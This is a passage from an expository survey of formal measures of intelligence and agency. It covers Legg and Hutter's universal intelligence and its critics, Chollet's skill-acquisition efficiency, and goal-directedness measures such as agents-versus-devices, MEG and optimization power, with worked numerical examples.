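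Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also require each environment to be balanced, which means that its rewards stay between −1 and 1 and a random agent can expect to score 0. If rewards are never negative, any agent can increase its total by acting for longer, even one that acts at random. Legg and Hutter's cap keeps the total finite, but it also makes the average reward per cycle shrink to zero. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe drop the cap and use the average reward instead of the total.

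In one example, a robot sees three cells, one holding a white ball and another a black ball, and presses the button for one cell. It earns 1 for choosing the white ball's cell, −1 for the black ball's and 0 for the empty one. The white ball is in the first cell half the time and in each of the others a quarter of the time. The black ball is never in the first cell and is equally likely to be in either of the others. A robot that always presses the first button averages 0.5, and one that always presses the second or always presses the third averages −0.25. Pressing at random averages 0, so the environment is balanced. A robot that always presses the button for the white ball's cell averages 1.

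Legg and Hutter could accept most of this as good test design. Leaving out environments that give every agent the same reward saves time without changing the ranking, and subtracting the random agent's score from every agent's score would not change it either. Leaving out all unbalanced environments can change the ranking, which matters most for very simple policies.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also hold that a general and well-founded test provides a definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter would object, since they used their analogy with randomness to warn against this. A test also needs settings, such as the number of environments and the time allowed for each, and it would be strange if changing them changed what intelligence is.

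### Time and the adaptive test

Legg and Hutter's formula counts interaction cycles but not the time they take. Two agents that always give the same answers get the same score, even if one takes a thousand times longer. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe think this makes intelligence look easier to build than it is, because an exhaustive search through every possibility would count as intelligent. They offer one version of their test that accounts for response time and one that doesn't, and recommend the first.

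Timing a test creates new ways to cheat. If the tester adds up the rewards earned in a minute, a fast agent that is barely better than random can beat a slow, clever one by acting more often. Averaging the reward per action prevents this, but an agent could then act at random until its average happened to be good, and stop. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore ignore more of the agent's record the longer it sits idle. If an agent makes ten moves in the first six seconds and then stops, only the first move counts at the end of the minute.

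The tester may not know how fast or clever an agent is, so the test adapts. It starts with the simplest environments and allows a microsecond for each. After every environment, the time allowance grows by half and the complexity level $\xi$ changes with the average reward $R$:

$$\xi_{\text{new}} = \xi\left(1 + \frac{R}{2}\right)$$

An agent at level 8 moves up to 10 if it averages 0.5 and down to 6 if it averages −0.5. A person would have no time to respond at first and would score 0 in the early environments. But the time allowance passes one second after 35 environments, which together take only about three seconds. The final score is the average reward over all environments, so the early zeros matter less as the test goes on.

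The score does not include the complexity an agent reaches, so two agents that level off at different complexities could finish with similar averages. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect that any agent that can learn will keep progressing to more complex environments, because these contain simple patterns that even a modest learner can exploit. They say this has yet to be confirmed for their measure of complexity. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) later conceded that a prototype of the test "does not measure intelligence properly".

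Legg and Hutter consider efficiency important but leave it out of their definition of intelligence. They argue that mentioning limited resources in the definition is either superfluous or wrong. If limits are unavoidable, every real agent faces them anyway, so the definition need not mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

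The rat example is a good argument against dividing performance by resources, but it has less force against a timed test, which measures what an agent can do in the time available. A chess player who needs a century for each move would be useless in a real match, but Legg and Hutter's environments set no limit on how long an agent takes to act. Time could be added by treating each tick of a clock as a cycle in which the agent may do nothing, but as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out, someone would then have to choose how long a tick lasts.

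### Difficulty as the simplest adequate policy

The adaptive test moves agents between more and less complex environments, but Hernández-Orallo and Dowe admit that complexity is an imperfect guide to difficulty. Go has simpler rules than chess but is still not easy to play well. A complex environment can also seem simple if an agent can reach its complicated part only through one particular sequence of actions. If that sequence has 20 actions, with two options for each, a random agent has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it.

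Another approach is to look at the policy an agent needs. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) defines the difficulty of a task as the logarithm of the number of computing steps required to find an acceptable policy. Suppose the simplest acceptable policy is a program of $L$ bits that runs for $S$ steps. An agent with no clues could try every program in order of length. It would have about $2^L$ programs to try and might spend $S$ steps on each, which comes to $2^L \times S$ steps. The logarithm of this is $L + \log_2 S$, which is Levin's formula applied to the policy:

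$$\text{difficulty}(\mu) = \min_{\pi \text{ acceptable in } \mu} \{\, \ell(\pi) + \log_2 \text{time}(\pi) \,\}$$

Legg and Hutter also call a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex, but measuring complexity by program length alone makes some hard problems count as easy. The earlier factoring task, with two random 300-digit primes in each round, is one example, because a program that tries every possible divisor is only a few lines long. If running time also counts, trying up to $10^{300}$ divisors adds almost 1,000 to the difficulty.

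Difficulty depends on what the tester accepts as success. Making legal moves is enough to finish a game of chess but not to beat a grandmaster. Difficulty also depends on the reference machine, as does any measure based on program length.

Letter puzzles that Hernández-Orallo devised in the late 1990s give the approach some support. The series a, d, g, j has a $Kt$ complexity of 9. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 because it interleaves two patterns, one running backwards through the alphabet and the other skipping every second letter. These complexity values were a good predictor of which puzzles people found hard.

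Legg and Hutter's reason for weighting environments by their own complexity still holds. Difficulty can be used without replacing those weights, as a scale for plotting an agent's successes and failures.

### Capability and generality

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, use difficulty in this way. They plot an agent's success rate $\psi(h)$ at each level of difficulty $h$, then summarise the curve with two numbers. Capability $\Psi$ is the area under the curve. Generality is the inverse of the spread $S$:

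$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh, \qquad S = \sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh - \Psi^2}, \qquad \text{generality} = \frac{1}{S}$$

The formula for spread compares an agent with a perfect generalist of the same capability, which solves every task up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it. A perfect generalist has a spread of 0. The spread grows when an agent fails easy tasks but solves enough harder ones to reach the same capability.

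Suppose system A solves every task up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder, while system B solves half the tasks at every level up to 10 and nothing harder.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | $1 \times 5 = 5$ | $0.5 \times 10 = 5$ |
| $\int h\,\psi(h)\,dh$ | 12.5 | 25 |
| Spread | $\sqrt{25 - 25} = 0$ | $\sqrt{50 - 25} = 5$ |
| Generality | infinite | 0.2 |

The systems are equally capable, but A is more predictable. If A solves a task of difficulty 4, it will solve every easier task. B might solve a task of difficulty 9 and fail one of difficulty 1. A third system that solved everything between 5 and 10 but nothing easier would also have a capability of 5, but its generality would be only 0.14.

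Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reject measuring generality by how evenly an agent scores across domains, because the result depends on how the tester divides up the tasks. A program that plays every board game and does nothing else looks general if each game is a separate domain, but narrow if all board games count as one.

Their own measure depends on the choice of difficulty scale. When they compared 419 programs for classifying iris flowers, the most capable was a neural network on one scale and a much simpler statistical method on another. The measure also doesn't account for how varied the tasks are. A program could be perfectly general on a set of mazes and be unable to do anything else, so the tester still has to choose a broad set of tasks.

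Legg and Hutter could reply that two numbers do not always produce a ranking. For example, it is unclear whether a system with a capability of 6 and a generality of 0.2 is more intelligent than system A. Universal intelligence can always compare two systems, but its single score does not separate capability from generality, so nobody could tell from Deep Blue's low score alone whether it is mediocre at everything or brilliant at one thing.

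### Weights that matter in practice

Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, keeps the weighted sum but changes the weights. People and practical AI systems have some general ability, but they also specialise in particular environments and goals. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, therefore defines "pragmatic general intelligence" relative to the environments and goals that are likely to come up. Leaving out some details about timing, the formula is:

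$$\sum_{\mu,\, g} \nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g, \mu)\,V^\pi_{\mu, g}$$

Here $\nu(\mu)$ is the weight of environment $\mu$, $\gamma(g, \mu)$ is the weight of goal $g$ in that environment, and $V^\pi_{\mu, g}$ is how well the agent achieves the goal. This separates goals from the environment, an approach Legg and Hutter had acknowledged would be more accurate than their own.

The choice of weights can reverse a ranking. In the earlier toy example, the learner scored 0.3375 and the chess specialist 0.031. If chess gets a weight of 0.9 and the "up" and alternation games get 0.05 each, the specialist scores 0.9 and the learner 0.09. Legg and Hutter would object that a definition of intelligence should not favour any particular set of environments or goals. Goertzel could answer that the choice of reference machine also favours some environments, and that his version at least makes the choice explicit.

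Goertzel and Monroe argue in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence* that any intelligence with limited resources will be partly specialised, combining general principles with structures that reflect the tasks and environments it developed in. Two such systems could do equally well in their own environments and badly in each other's. Since a specialist can score well on the pragmatic measure, Goertzel adds a separate "degree of generality" to distinguish general AI from narrow AI. It is higher when a system's success is spread over more combinations of goals and environments, so it depends on how the tester separates one goal or environment from another.

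Goertzel's other measure, "efficient pragmatic general intelligence", also accounts for the computing resources an agent uses to achieve its goals. If one agent scores 0.9 with 100 units of computing and another scores 0.3 with 10 units, the second ranks higher because it scores 0.03 per unit and the first scores 0.009. Legg and Hutter's example of the rat applies directly here. A ratio is useful for deciding which system to buy, but it can give a very high score to a system that achieves little and uses almost no computing resources.

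### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that performance is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can raise it by building knowledge of a task into a system or training it on unlimited data. A high score is then little evidence of how the system would handle a task that nobody had prepared it for. Chen points out that we judge children similarly, and are more likely to call a child gifted for learning quickly than for knowing many facts.

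Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. He separates the "intelligent system", which learns, from the "skill program" that it produces, and attributes intelligence only to the system. During training, the system receives situations from a task, responds to them, gets feedback and revises the skill program. The tester then freezes the program and tries it on new situations. A method for training neural networks to play games is an intelligent system in this sense, and a network trained to play one game is a skill program.

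With slightly simplified notation, his formula is:

$$I = \underset{T}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} \Pr(C)\,\frac{D}{P + E}\right]$$

- $T$ is a task, and the formula averages over all the tasks in a chosen scope.
- $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and $\omega_T$ is the value the tester places on solving it.
- $C$ is a curriculum, a course of training that brings the system up to the required skill. $\Pr(C)$ is its probability. Courses that fail contribute nothing, so a system that succeeds only some of the time scores lower.
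- $D$ is the generalization difficulty, or how far the task requires going beyond the training examples.
- $P$ stands for priors, the relevant knowledge that the system starts with.
- $E$ stands for experience, the relevant new information that it receives during training.

Chollet measures the last three using Kolmogorov complexity. $D$ is based on the shortest program that solves the task. It is the fraction of that program that a programmer would still have to supply if they already had the system in its initial state and the shortest program that would have been perfect in training. Chollet's text describes $D$ as the fraction that is "explained", but his formula gives the fraction that is not explained, and his argument depends on the latter.

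Chollet illustrates generalization with points on a line that a program has to label true or false. In training, −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The shortest rule that fits labels all positive numbers true and the rest false, but it mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. He concludes that the simplest account of the past may discard information that is useful later.

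$P$ is the fraction of the solution that the system already contains, so irrelevant knowledge adds almost nothing to $P$. $E$ is the sum of the useful new information at each training step, as a fraction of the same solution. Information that the system fails to absorb counts again when it reappears. If a fast learner needs only the first ten steps of a hundred-step course, the other ninety add nothing to its $E$, whereas a slow learner may need all hundred.

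The figures below are invented. They show the value of $D/(P + E)$ for four systems that all reach the same skill.

| System | $D$ | $P$ | $E$ | $D/(P+E)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Slow learner | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.25 |
| Most of the solution built in | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Whole solution built in | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Built-in knowledge lowers a system's score in two ways, by raising $P$ and by leaving less of the solution to count towards $D$. A system that starts with the whole solution scores zero however well it performs. Block's look-up table never has to learn, so it scores zero on Chollet's measure, even though it can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score on Legg and Hutter's. However, Chollet's measure requires the tester to know what was inside the system at the start, which Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid.

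Chollet also rejects their single scale for all possible agents. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. Good runners tend to be good at swimming and sit-ups too, so it makes sense to talk about general fitness, but even a very fit person could not survive on the surface of Venus. Human intelligence also has limits. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, but they do worse than a simple rule of thumb at finding the longest. Chollet concludes that a measure needs a definite scope, and recommends tasks that matter to humans. For a fair comparison, he would test machines that start with roughly the knowledge people are born with, such as that objects do not suddenly vanish.

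Legg and Hutter can reasonably reply that their measure already rewards fast learners, because a slow learner misses out on reward while it is learning. They could add that nobody can prepare a system for every computable environment. However, if a few simple environments carry most of the weight in the measure, a designer could program a system with the right responses to those, and it would earn about as much reward as a system that had to learn them.

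Another objection is that a system can be intelligent after it has stopped learning. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) distinguishes the rate at which a system acquires useful structure from the amount it already has. A trained system that no longer learns has an acquisition rate of zero, but that does not mean it has no intelligence. Chollet would say that such a system has skill, and that the intelligence belongs to the process that produced it. *From AGI to ASI*, by Legg, Hutter and others, makes a similar distinction by classing AIXI with training methods rather than trained models.

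Part of this dispute is about how to use the word "intelligence". *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything we mean by the term. Chollet says he wants a definition that is useful for research, and does not claim to have found the one true definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the practical concern that tests based on his definition, such as the ARC-AGI benchmarks, may only measure aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle.

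Chollet's formula accounts only for information, so a program could spend a million years searching through possible solutions and still score well, provided it needed little data. He suggests that other versions could include computation, time, energy or risk. *A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes one for living things. It divides the competence gained by the sum of the data, energy, development and time required, and multiplies the result by how well the organism stays viable. Adding these quantities requires a rule for converting between them, such as how many joules count as an hour.

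### Insufficient knowledge and resources

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as an information-processing system's ability to adapt to its surroundings when its knowledge and resources are insufficient. Such a system has finite computing power, new tasks can arrive at any time, and it cannot rule out experiences that contradict what it has learned.

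A doctor in an emergency room works under these conditions, with incomplete test results, no time to consider every possible illness, and the chance that another patient may arrive at any moment. A program that sorts a list of names does its job perfectly, but Wang would not call that intelligence because the program has a complete method and enough time to carry it out.

Wang's definition describes a kind of system and does not provide a score. Like Chollet, he separates the ability to learn from the skills that result. But he also requires the system to work with limited computing power. Neither the million-year search nor AIXI therefore counts as intelligent, even though AIXI is at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale.

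Legg and Hutter's argument that resource limits are either superfluous or wrong applies directly to Wang. He can answer that limits are not superfluous, because they change what it makes sense to do. An agent with a deadline has to decide which hypotheses to ignore, so we may not learn much about how to build one by studying an agent with unlimited computing power, which should consider every hypothesis.

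The second half is harder to answer. If an intelligent system gained enough knowledge and computing power to solve all its problems outright, it would perform better but no longer meet Wang's conditions. He could say that what matters is whether the system can still cope when resources run short. But that is an ability to succeed under certain conditions, which Legg and Hutter could try to measure by adding environments with deadlines.

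## Agency inferred from behaviour

Legg and Hutter's measure and most competing measures score how well a system achieves a given goal, such as collecting reward. The score does not show whether the system has a goal of its own. Other researchers instead start with a system's behaviour, look for a goal that would explain it, and treat the system as an agent to the degree that the goal explains the behaviour better than a mechanism does.

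### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several ways of predicting what a system will do. In the physical stance, we work from the laws of physics and the system's make-up. In the design stance, we assume that the system will work as its designer intended. In the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. We then predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants in light of those beliefs.

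Dennett held that we are justified in ascribing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Suppose Deep Blue's opponent leaves a queen undefended. To predict Deep Blue's next move, we would have to trace currents through the hardware if we took the physical stance, or step through the program if we took the design stance. With the intentional stance, we can predict almost at once that Deep Blue will take the queen, because it "wants" to win and "knows" where the pieces are.

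McCarthy defended a similar view of machines, including his thermostat with beliefs. He argued that ascribing beliefs to a machine is useful even when we can read its program, because the program does not reveal the machine's current state and a simulation might run a billion times too slowly to be useful. Ascribing beliefs can also help with repairs. If the heating stays off in a freezing room, a repairer who thinks "the thermostat believes the room is warm" has a reason to check the sensor.

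McCarthy required that ascribing a mental state to a machine convey information, for instance by distinguishing the machine's present state from others it might be in. Saying that a thermostat believes the room is too cold meets this requirement because the thermostat believes something else at other times, whereas saying that a stone wants to obey gravity does not, because this is equally true of every stone at every moment.

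### Some goal always fits

The main objection to inferring goals from behaviour is that every behaviour fits some goal. Any policy is optimal under a reward of 1 whenever the system does what that policy would have done and 0 otherwise. By this method, a falling stone would have the goal of following exactly the path it falls along, and someone who guesses at random in the Two Coins Game would have the goal of making exactly those guesses.

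Contrived beliefs can make any behaviour look rational, just as contrived goals can. A system that sits still all day might want to win at chess but believe that any movement would lead to disaster. If an agent is anything whose behaviour would be rational given some combination of beliefs and goals, then everything is an agent.

One remedy is to prefer goals with short descriptions. *Goals and short descriptions* gives the example of a system trained to leave a maze. The reward function only has to detect the exit, and the same short procedure works in a much larger maze. A contrived goal would have to specify the right move in every square, so its description would grow with the maze.

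A short goal is not enough to show agency, however. A robot that always turns left has a very short goal, to turn left, but mentioning that goal adds nothing to the description of its behaviour. A measure of agency therefore needs something to compare the goal with, and the main proposals use different comparisons.

### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) use "agent" more narrowly than Legg and Hutter had, for a system that we describe by the goal it pursues. They call a system a device when we describe it by a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. Since we can describe any system either way, they calculate how probable each description is, given the system's behaviour.

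For devices, they take every rule $d$ in some class, give it a weight $w_d$, and calculate how probable it makes the observed outputs $y$, given the inputs $x$. For agents, they take every goal $u$ in some class and work out the best action at each step. They assume that an agent takes a best action with probability $1 - \epsilon$ and some other action with probability $\epsilon$. Nobody knows $\epsilon$ in advance, so they average over its possible values, which allows for clumsy agents. If $\pi_u$ is the resulting policy for goal $u$, the two totals are:

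$$M_d = \sum_d w_d\, d(y \mid x), \qquad M_g = \sum_u w_u\, \pi_u(y \mid x)$$

Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g}{M_d + M_g}$$

The weights matter because a long enough rule can reproduce any behaviour perfectly. Orseau and colleagues suggest weighting each description by $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits. Suppose the shortest rule that reproduces a robot's path takes 12 bits, and a 5-bit goal predicts the path equally well. If these are the only candidates, the odds are $2^7$, or 128 to 1, in favour of an agent.

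They discuss some of Dennett's examples in these terms. A thermostat is "on the knife edge", because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting". A falling stone is a device, because Newton's laws predict its whole path, while a desire to reach the ground would not explain the path's shape.

Their example of a reactive agent is the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which can play well without looking ahead to future moves. We can describe the network as an agent by saying that its goal is to win at Go, whereas describing it as a device would require listing an enormous number of apparently arbitrary numerical weights. On this account, a system can be an agent without doing any planning.

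In the Go example, knowing that the network's goal is to win helps us predict its next move only if we can work out which moves are good, and that takes computation. If we ignore the amount of computation, a device description can predict moves in the same way, by combining a general-purpose planner with the goal of winning. The planner adds a fixed number of bits, so the device description can never be worse than the agent description by more than that, however many games we watch.

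To avoid this, Orseau and colleagues consider penalising devices for computing time as well as length, much as Levin's measure does. But their calculation doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so a contrived goal could then score better than a plain rule. They suggest doubling the penalty for the goal's length to compensate.

Suppose a device rule takes 20 bits and its running time adds 10, for a total of 30. A contrived goal that copies the rule takes about 20 bits, so it wins by 10. Counting the goal's bits twice raises its total to about 40, and the device wins. A simple goal of 5 bits would total only 10 and still beat the device. But if the running time added 25 bits instead of 10, the device would total 45 and the contrived goal would win again, so doubling the goal's bits does not solve the problem in general.

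Orseau and colleagues tested a simpler version of the calculation in a small grid world with walls and four coloured balloons. They moved a triangle around the grid and calculated whether each path looked more like an agent's or a device's. The device rules could depend only on what was in front of the triangle and on its last move. This gave 24 situations with four possible moves in each, which allows about 280 trillion fixed rules. The calculation also allowed for random deviations from those rules. The agents had only four possible goals, one for each balloon.

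The table shows how surprising each path was under the two descriptions, measured as the negative natural logarithm of its probability. A lower value means the description predicted the path better, and a difference of 2.3 means one description made the path ten times as probable as the other did.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
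| Turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Towards magenta, then to green | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The clumsy route to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of agency than the direct route to the magenta one, with odds of nearly 100,000 to 1 compared with about 940 to 1. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the detours.

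The path that changes direction is classified as an agent's only because the agent description allows the goal to change, with probability $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$. If the goal is fixed, the agent description scores 92.1 and the device description wins. Allowing the goal to change is reasonable here, but it gives the agent description more freedom to fit any behaviour.

The random path gets a 92% probability of coming from a device, but neither description fits it well. Treating every move as an equally likely choice among four would give a score of 138.6, which is better than either description's score. The calculation assumes that one of the two descriptions is right, so the 92% means only that the device description fits better than the other.

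These results agree with common sense, but they do not test the objection that some goal always fits. The experiments allowed only four goals, and running in circles was not one of them. That goal would have explained the circling triangle's path well, and the outcome would then have depended on its weight. The choice of device rules matters too, because a rule with more memory could have followed the corridors to a balloon. The experiments show that the method can distinguish agents from devices, given sensible lists of both.

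### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG) as how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it is pursuing a particular goal than by assuming that it acts at random. MEG does not compare the goal-based explanation with a mechanistic one.

To predict what a system with a given goal will do, we also need to know how good it is at achieving it. MacDermott and colleagues consider every possible level of success. For each level, they find the most random policy that achieves it, so that their prediction assumes nothing about the system except its goal and its competence. ("Entropy" is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) They then choose the policy from this set that best predicts the system's actual behaviour. With $U$ as the goal and $\Pi_U$ as the set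 of most random policies, the score is:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi \left[ \sum_D \left( \log_2 \pi'(D) - \log_2 \frac{1}{n_D} \right) \right]$$

Here $D$ is a decision with $n_D$ options, and $\pi'(D)$ is the probability that the predicting policy assigns to the system's chosen option, given what the system observes. The second logarithm subtracts the score of a prediction that treats all options as equally likely.

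Their main example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves one way or the other. If the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability $p$, the best prediction also gives that move a probability of $p$, and the score is:

$$\text{MEG} = 1 + p \log_2 p + (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit. If it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the formula gives $1 - 0.258 - 0.464$, or about 0.28 bits. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their figures for the same three mice are 0.69, 0.19 and 0.

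A mouse that always moves away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because that behaviour is equally unlikely by chance. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

Under this measure, habits that the goal does not explain do not raise the score. A mouse that always moves right is as predictable as one that always goes to the cheese, but it finds the cheese only half the time and scores 0. Another mouse always succeeds when the cheese is on the right but only 60% of the time when it is on the left, so it succeeds 80% of the time overall. It scores 0.28, the same as a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time on each side.

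MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores 0 for any goal that it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that if there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse looking for cheese is indistinguishable from one wandering about. They conclude that the measure fails to separate having a goal from being able to achieve it. The criticism is fair if the score is meant to show what the mouse wants. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score more modestly, as the evidence that certain variables provide about goal-directedness, and add that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goals.

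If nobody knows what the goal might be, the tester can choose some target variables, such as the mouse's position, and look for the goal involving them that gives the highest score. MEG does not penalise complicated goals, so this search can produce contrived ones. MacDermott and colleagues guard against these by leaving the system's own actions out of the target variables. If the actions were included, every deterministic policy could get the maximum score, because its goal could be defined as doing exactly what it does. They point out that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would be uninformative for this reason.

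Leaving out the actions helps only if the target does not record them indirectly. If a robot keeps a log of its movements and the log is part of the target, a contrived goal can refer to the log, and the robot gets the maximum score again. The mouse that always moves right scores 0 if the target is whether it gets the cheese, but 1 bit if the target is whether it ends up on the right. Protection against contrived goals therefore depends on which target the tester chooses.

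MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without entering the cliff squares in between. At each step there is a 30% chance that wind will push it one square above where its move would have taken it. The system earns 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for entering a cliff square, and loses 1 for entering any other square.

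One experiment started with the best policy and replaced a growing share of its moves with random ones. As this share rose from 10% to 90%, the score for the actual goal fell from 2.4 to less than 0.01, in units of natural logarithms, and the score for the best goal that a neural network could find fell from 26.1 to 0.09. A good measure should behave this way, since a nearly random policy should not appear to pursue any goal.

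In the other experiment, they made the task easier by enlarging the goal area from one square to four, and measured the best policy for each version:

| Squares in goal area | Score for actual goal | Score for best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues say the middle column falls because more policies do well when the task is easier, so success is weaker evidence of a goal. The small rise from three squares to four does not fit this explanation. With one square, the best goal found scores lower than the actual goal, which can happen because the neural network's search may miss the best candidate.

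The right-hand column stays high because the policy always heads for the nearest part of the goal area. A goal that rewards only those squares explains the behaviour better than the actual goal does. The search can therefore find a simple, predictive goal that differs from the one the policy was optimal for.

Rajcic and Søgaard raise a related problem about how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese or just something to eat. All three goals predict the same behaviour until someone moves the cheese or replaces it with another food. Rajcic and Søgaard go further and deny that any measure of goal-directedness can be objective.

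The ambiguity extends over time. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, the system must be at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. A tester can therefore detect long-term planning without waiting a week, but may not be able to tell whether the system is pursuing tomorrow's state for its own sake.

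They also acknowledge that the score reflects only the situations a system encounters. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead to different parts of the environment. A goal may also predict behaviour well in familiar situations and fail in new ones. They suggest that causal tests, which deliberately change the situation, might help identify the true goal.

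Since MEG compares goals only with chance, it can give simple devices high scores. A thermostat that always chooses correctly between on and off scores 1 bit per decision, the maximum for two options. If a chess program chooses among 30 legal moves on each of 40 turns, its maximum score for the game is about 196 bits. At one decision a minute, the thermostat would reach that total in just over three hours. MEG can show that a system's success is not due to chance, but not that a goal explains the system's behaviour better than a simple rule does.

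### Optimization power

An earlier proposal also measures success against chance, but it considers only the outcome, not the individual decisions. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) ranks all possible outcomes by a system's preferences and calculates the share that are at least as good as the one the system achieved. Optimization power is the negative base-2 logarithm of this share. If one in a million outcomes is at least as good, the system has about 20 bits of optimization power, because $2^{20}$ is roughly a million.

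The result depends on what would have happened without the system. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) represents this as a default probability distribution over outcomes. Suppose that without heating, a room would be close to the thermostat's setting one hour in a thousand in January and half the time in May. Keeping the room at that temperature then takes about 10 bits of optimization power in January and 1 bit in May, although the thermostat works the same way in both months.

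Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, considered the objection that some goal fits any outcome. If a coin lands 30 times in a random-looking order, someone could claim that a mind wanted exactly that sequence, which would take 30 bits of optimization power to produce. He replied that mentioning a mind should make the whole description shorter. That description must include what the mind wants, how powerful it is, and whatever this fails to predict. Stating the 30 flips as the goal takes about 30 bits, so the description gets no shorter.

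He also required that there be no better description without a goal. If a coin always lands heads, "the coin always lands heads" is simpler than "the coin always wants to land heads". Goals are most useful when we can predict a system's final result but not the steps it will take. For example, if we block a corridor in a maze, we may be confident that a robot will reach the exit without knowing which way it will go next.

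This makes agency depend partly on the observer. Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind might predict people without the intentional stance, by modelling their brains like the moving parts of a machine. Orseau and colleagues' calculation also depends on the observer if the weights reflect what an observer knows and can compute.

One reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that a high score is not always evidence of an optimizer. Suppose we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome of 10 bits is then evidence against an optimizer, even though the chance of doing that well at random is only 1 in 1,024. We need to compare how likely the outcome is with an optimizer and without one. Orseau and colleagues make this comparison, which requires them to specify how agents behave.

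An outcome can also be lucky. Someone who wins a lottery with odds of ten million to one achieves an outcome worth 23 bits without any skill. Yudkowsky suggests that if we know the likely consequences of a plan, we can measure the plan instead, by asking how few of the possible plans have an equally good expected result.

### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a measure that applies this idea to whole policies and subtracts a charge for the goal. Let $q_U(\pi)$ be the share of policies that can expect to do at least as well as $\pi$ on goal $U$, and let $K(U)$ be the length of the goal's shortest description. Leaving out a further charge for the system's beliefs, its goal-directed intelligence is:

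$$g(\pi) = \max_U \left[ -\log_2 q_U(\pi) - K(U) \right]$$

A machine that has to answer yes or no in each of ten situations has $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible policies. If only its actual policy achieves some goal, the share of policies that achieve it is 1/1024, which gives 10 bits. If the goal takes 4 bits to describe, the machine's score is $10 - 4 = 6$ bits. A contrived goal that lists the right answer for each situation also has a share of 1/1024, but the list takes 10 bits to describe, so the score is 0.

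Subtracting a goal's complexity from the score also limits high scores that arise by coincidence. A randomly chosen policy has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being the best for any one goal in this example, but with enough goals to choose from, it will probably be the best for some of them. To score at least 6 bits, a policy must be in the top 1/1,024 for a 4-bit goal and the top 1/65,536 for a 10-bit goal. Because the weights $2^{-K(U)}$ add up to no more than 1, the chance that a random policy scores at least 6 bits on one or more goals is at most $2^{-6}$, or 1 in 64. In general, the chance that it scores $g$ bits or more is at most $2^{-g}$.

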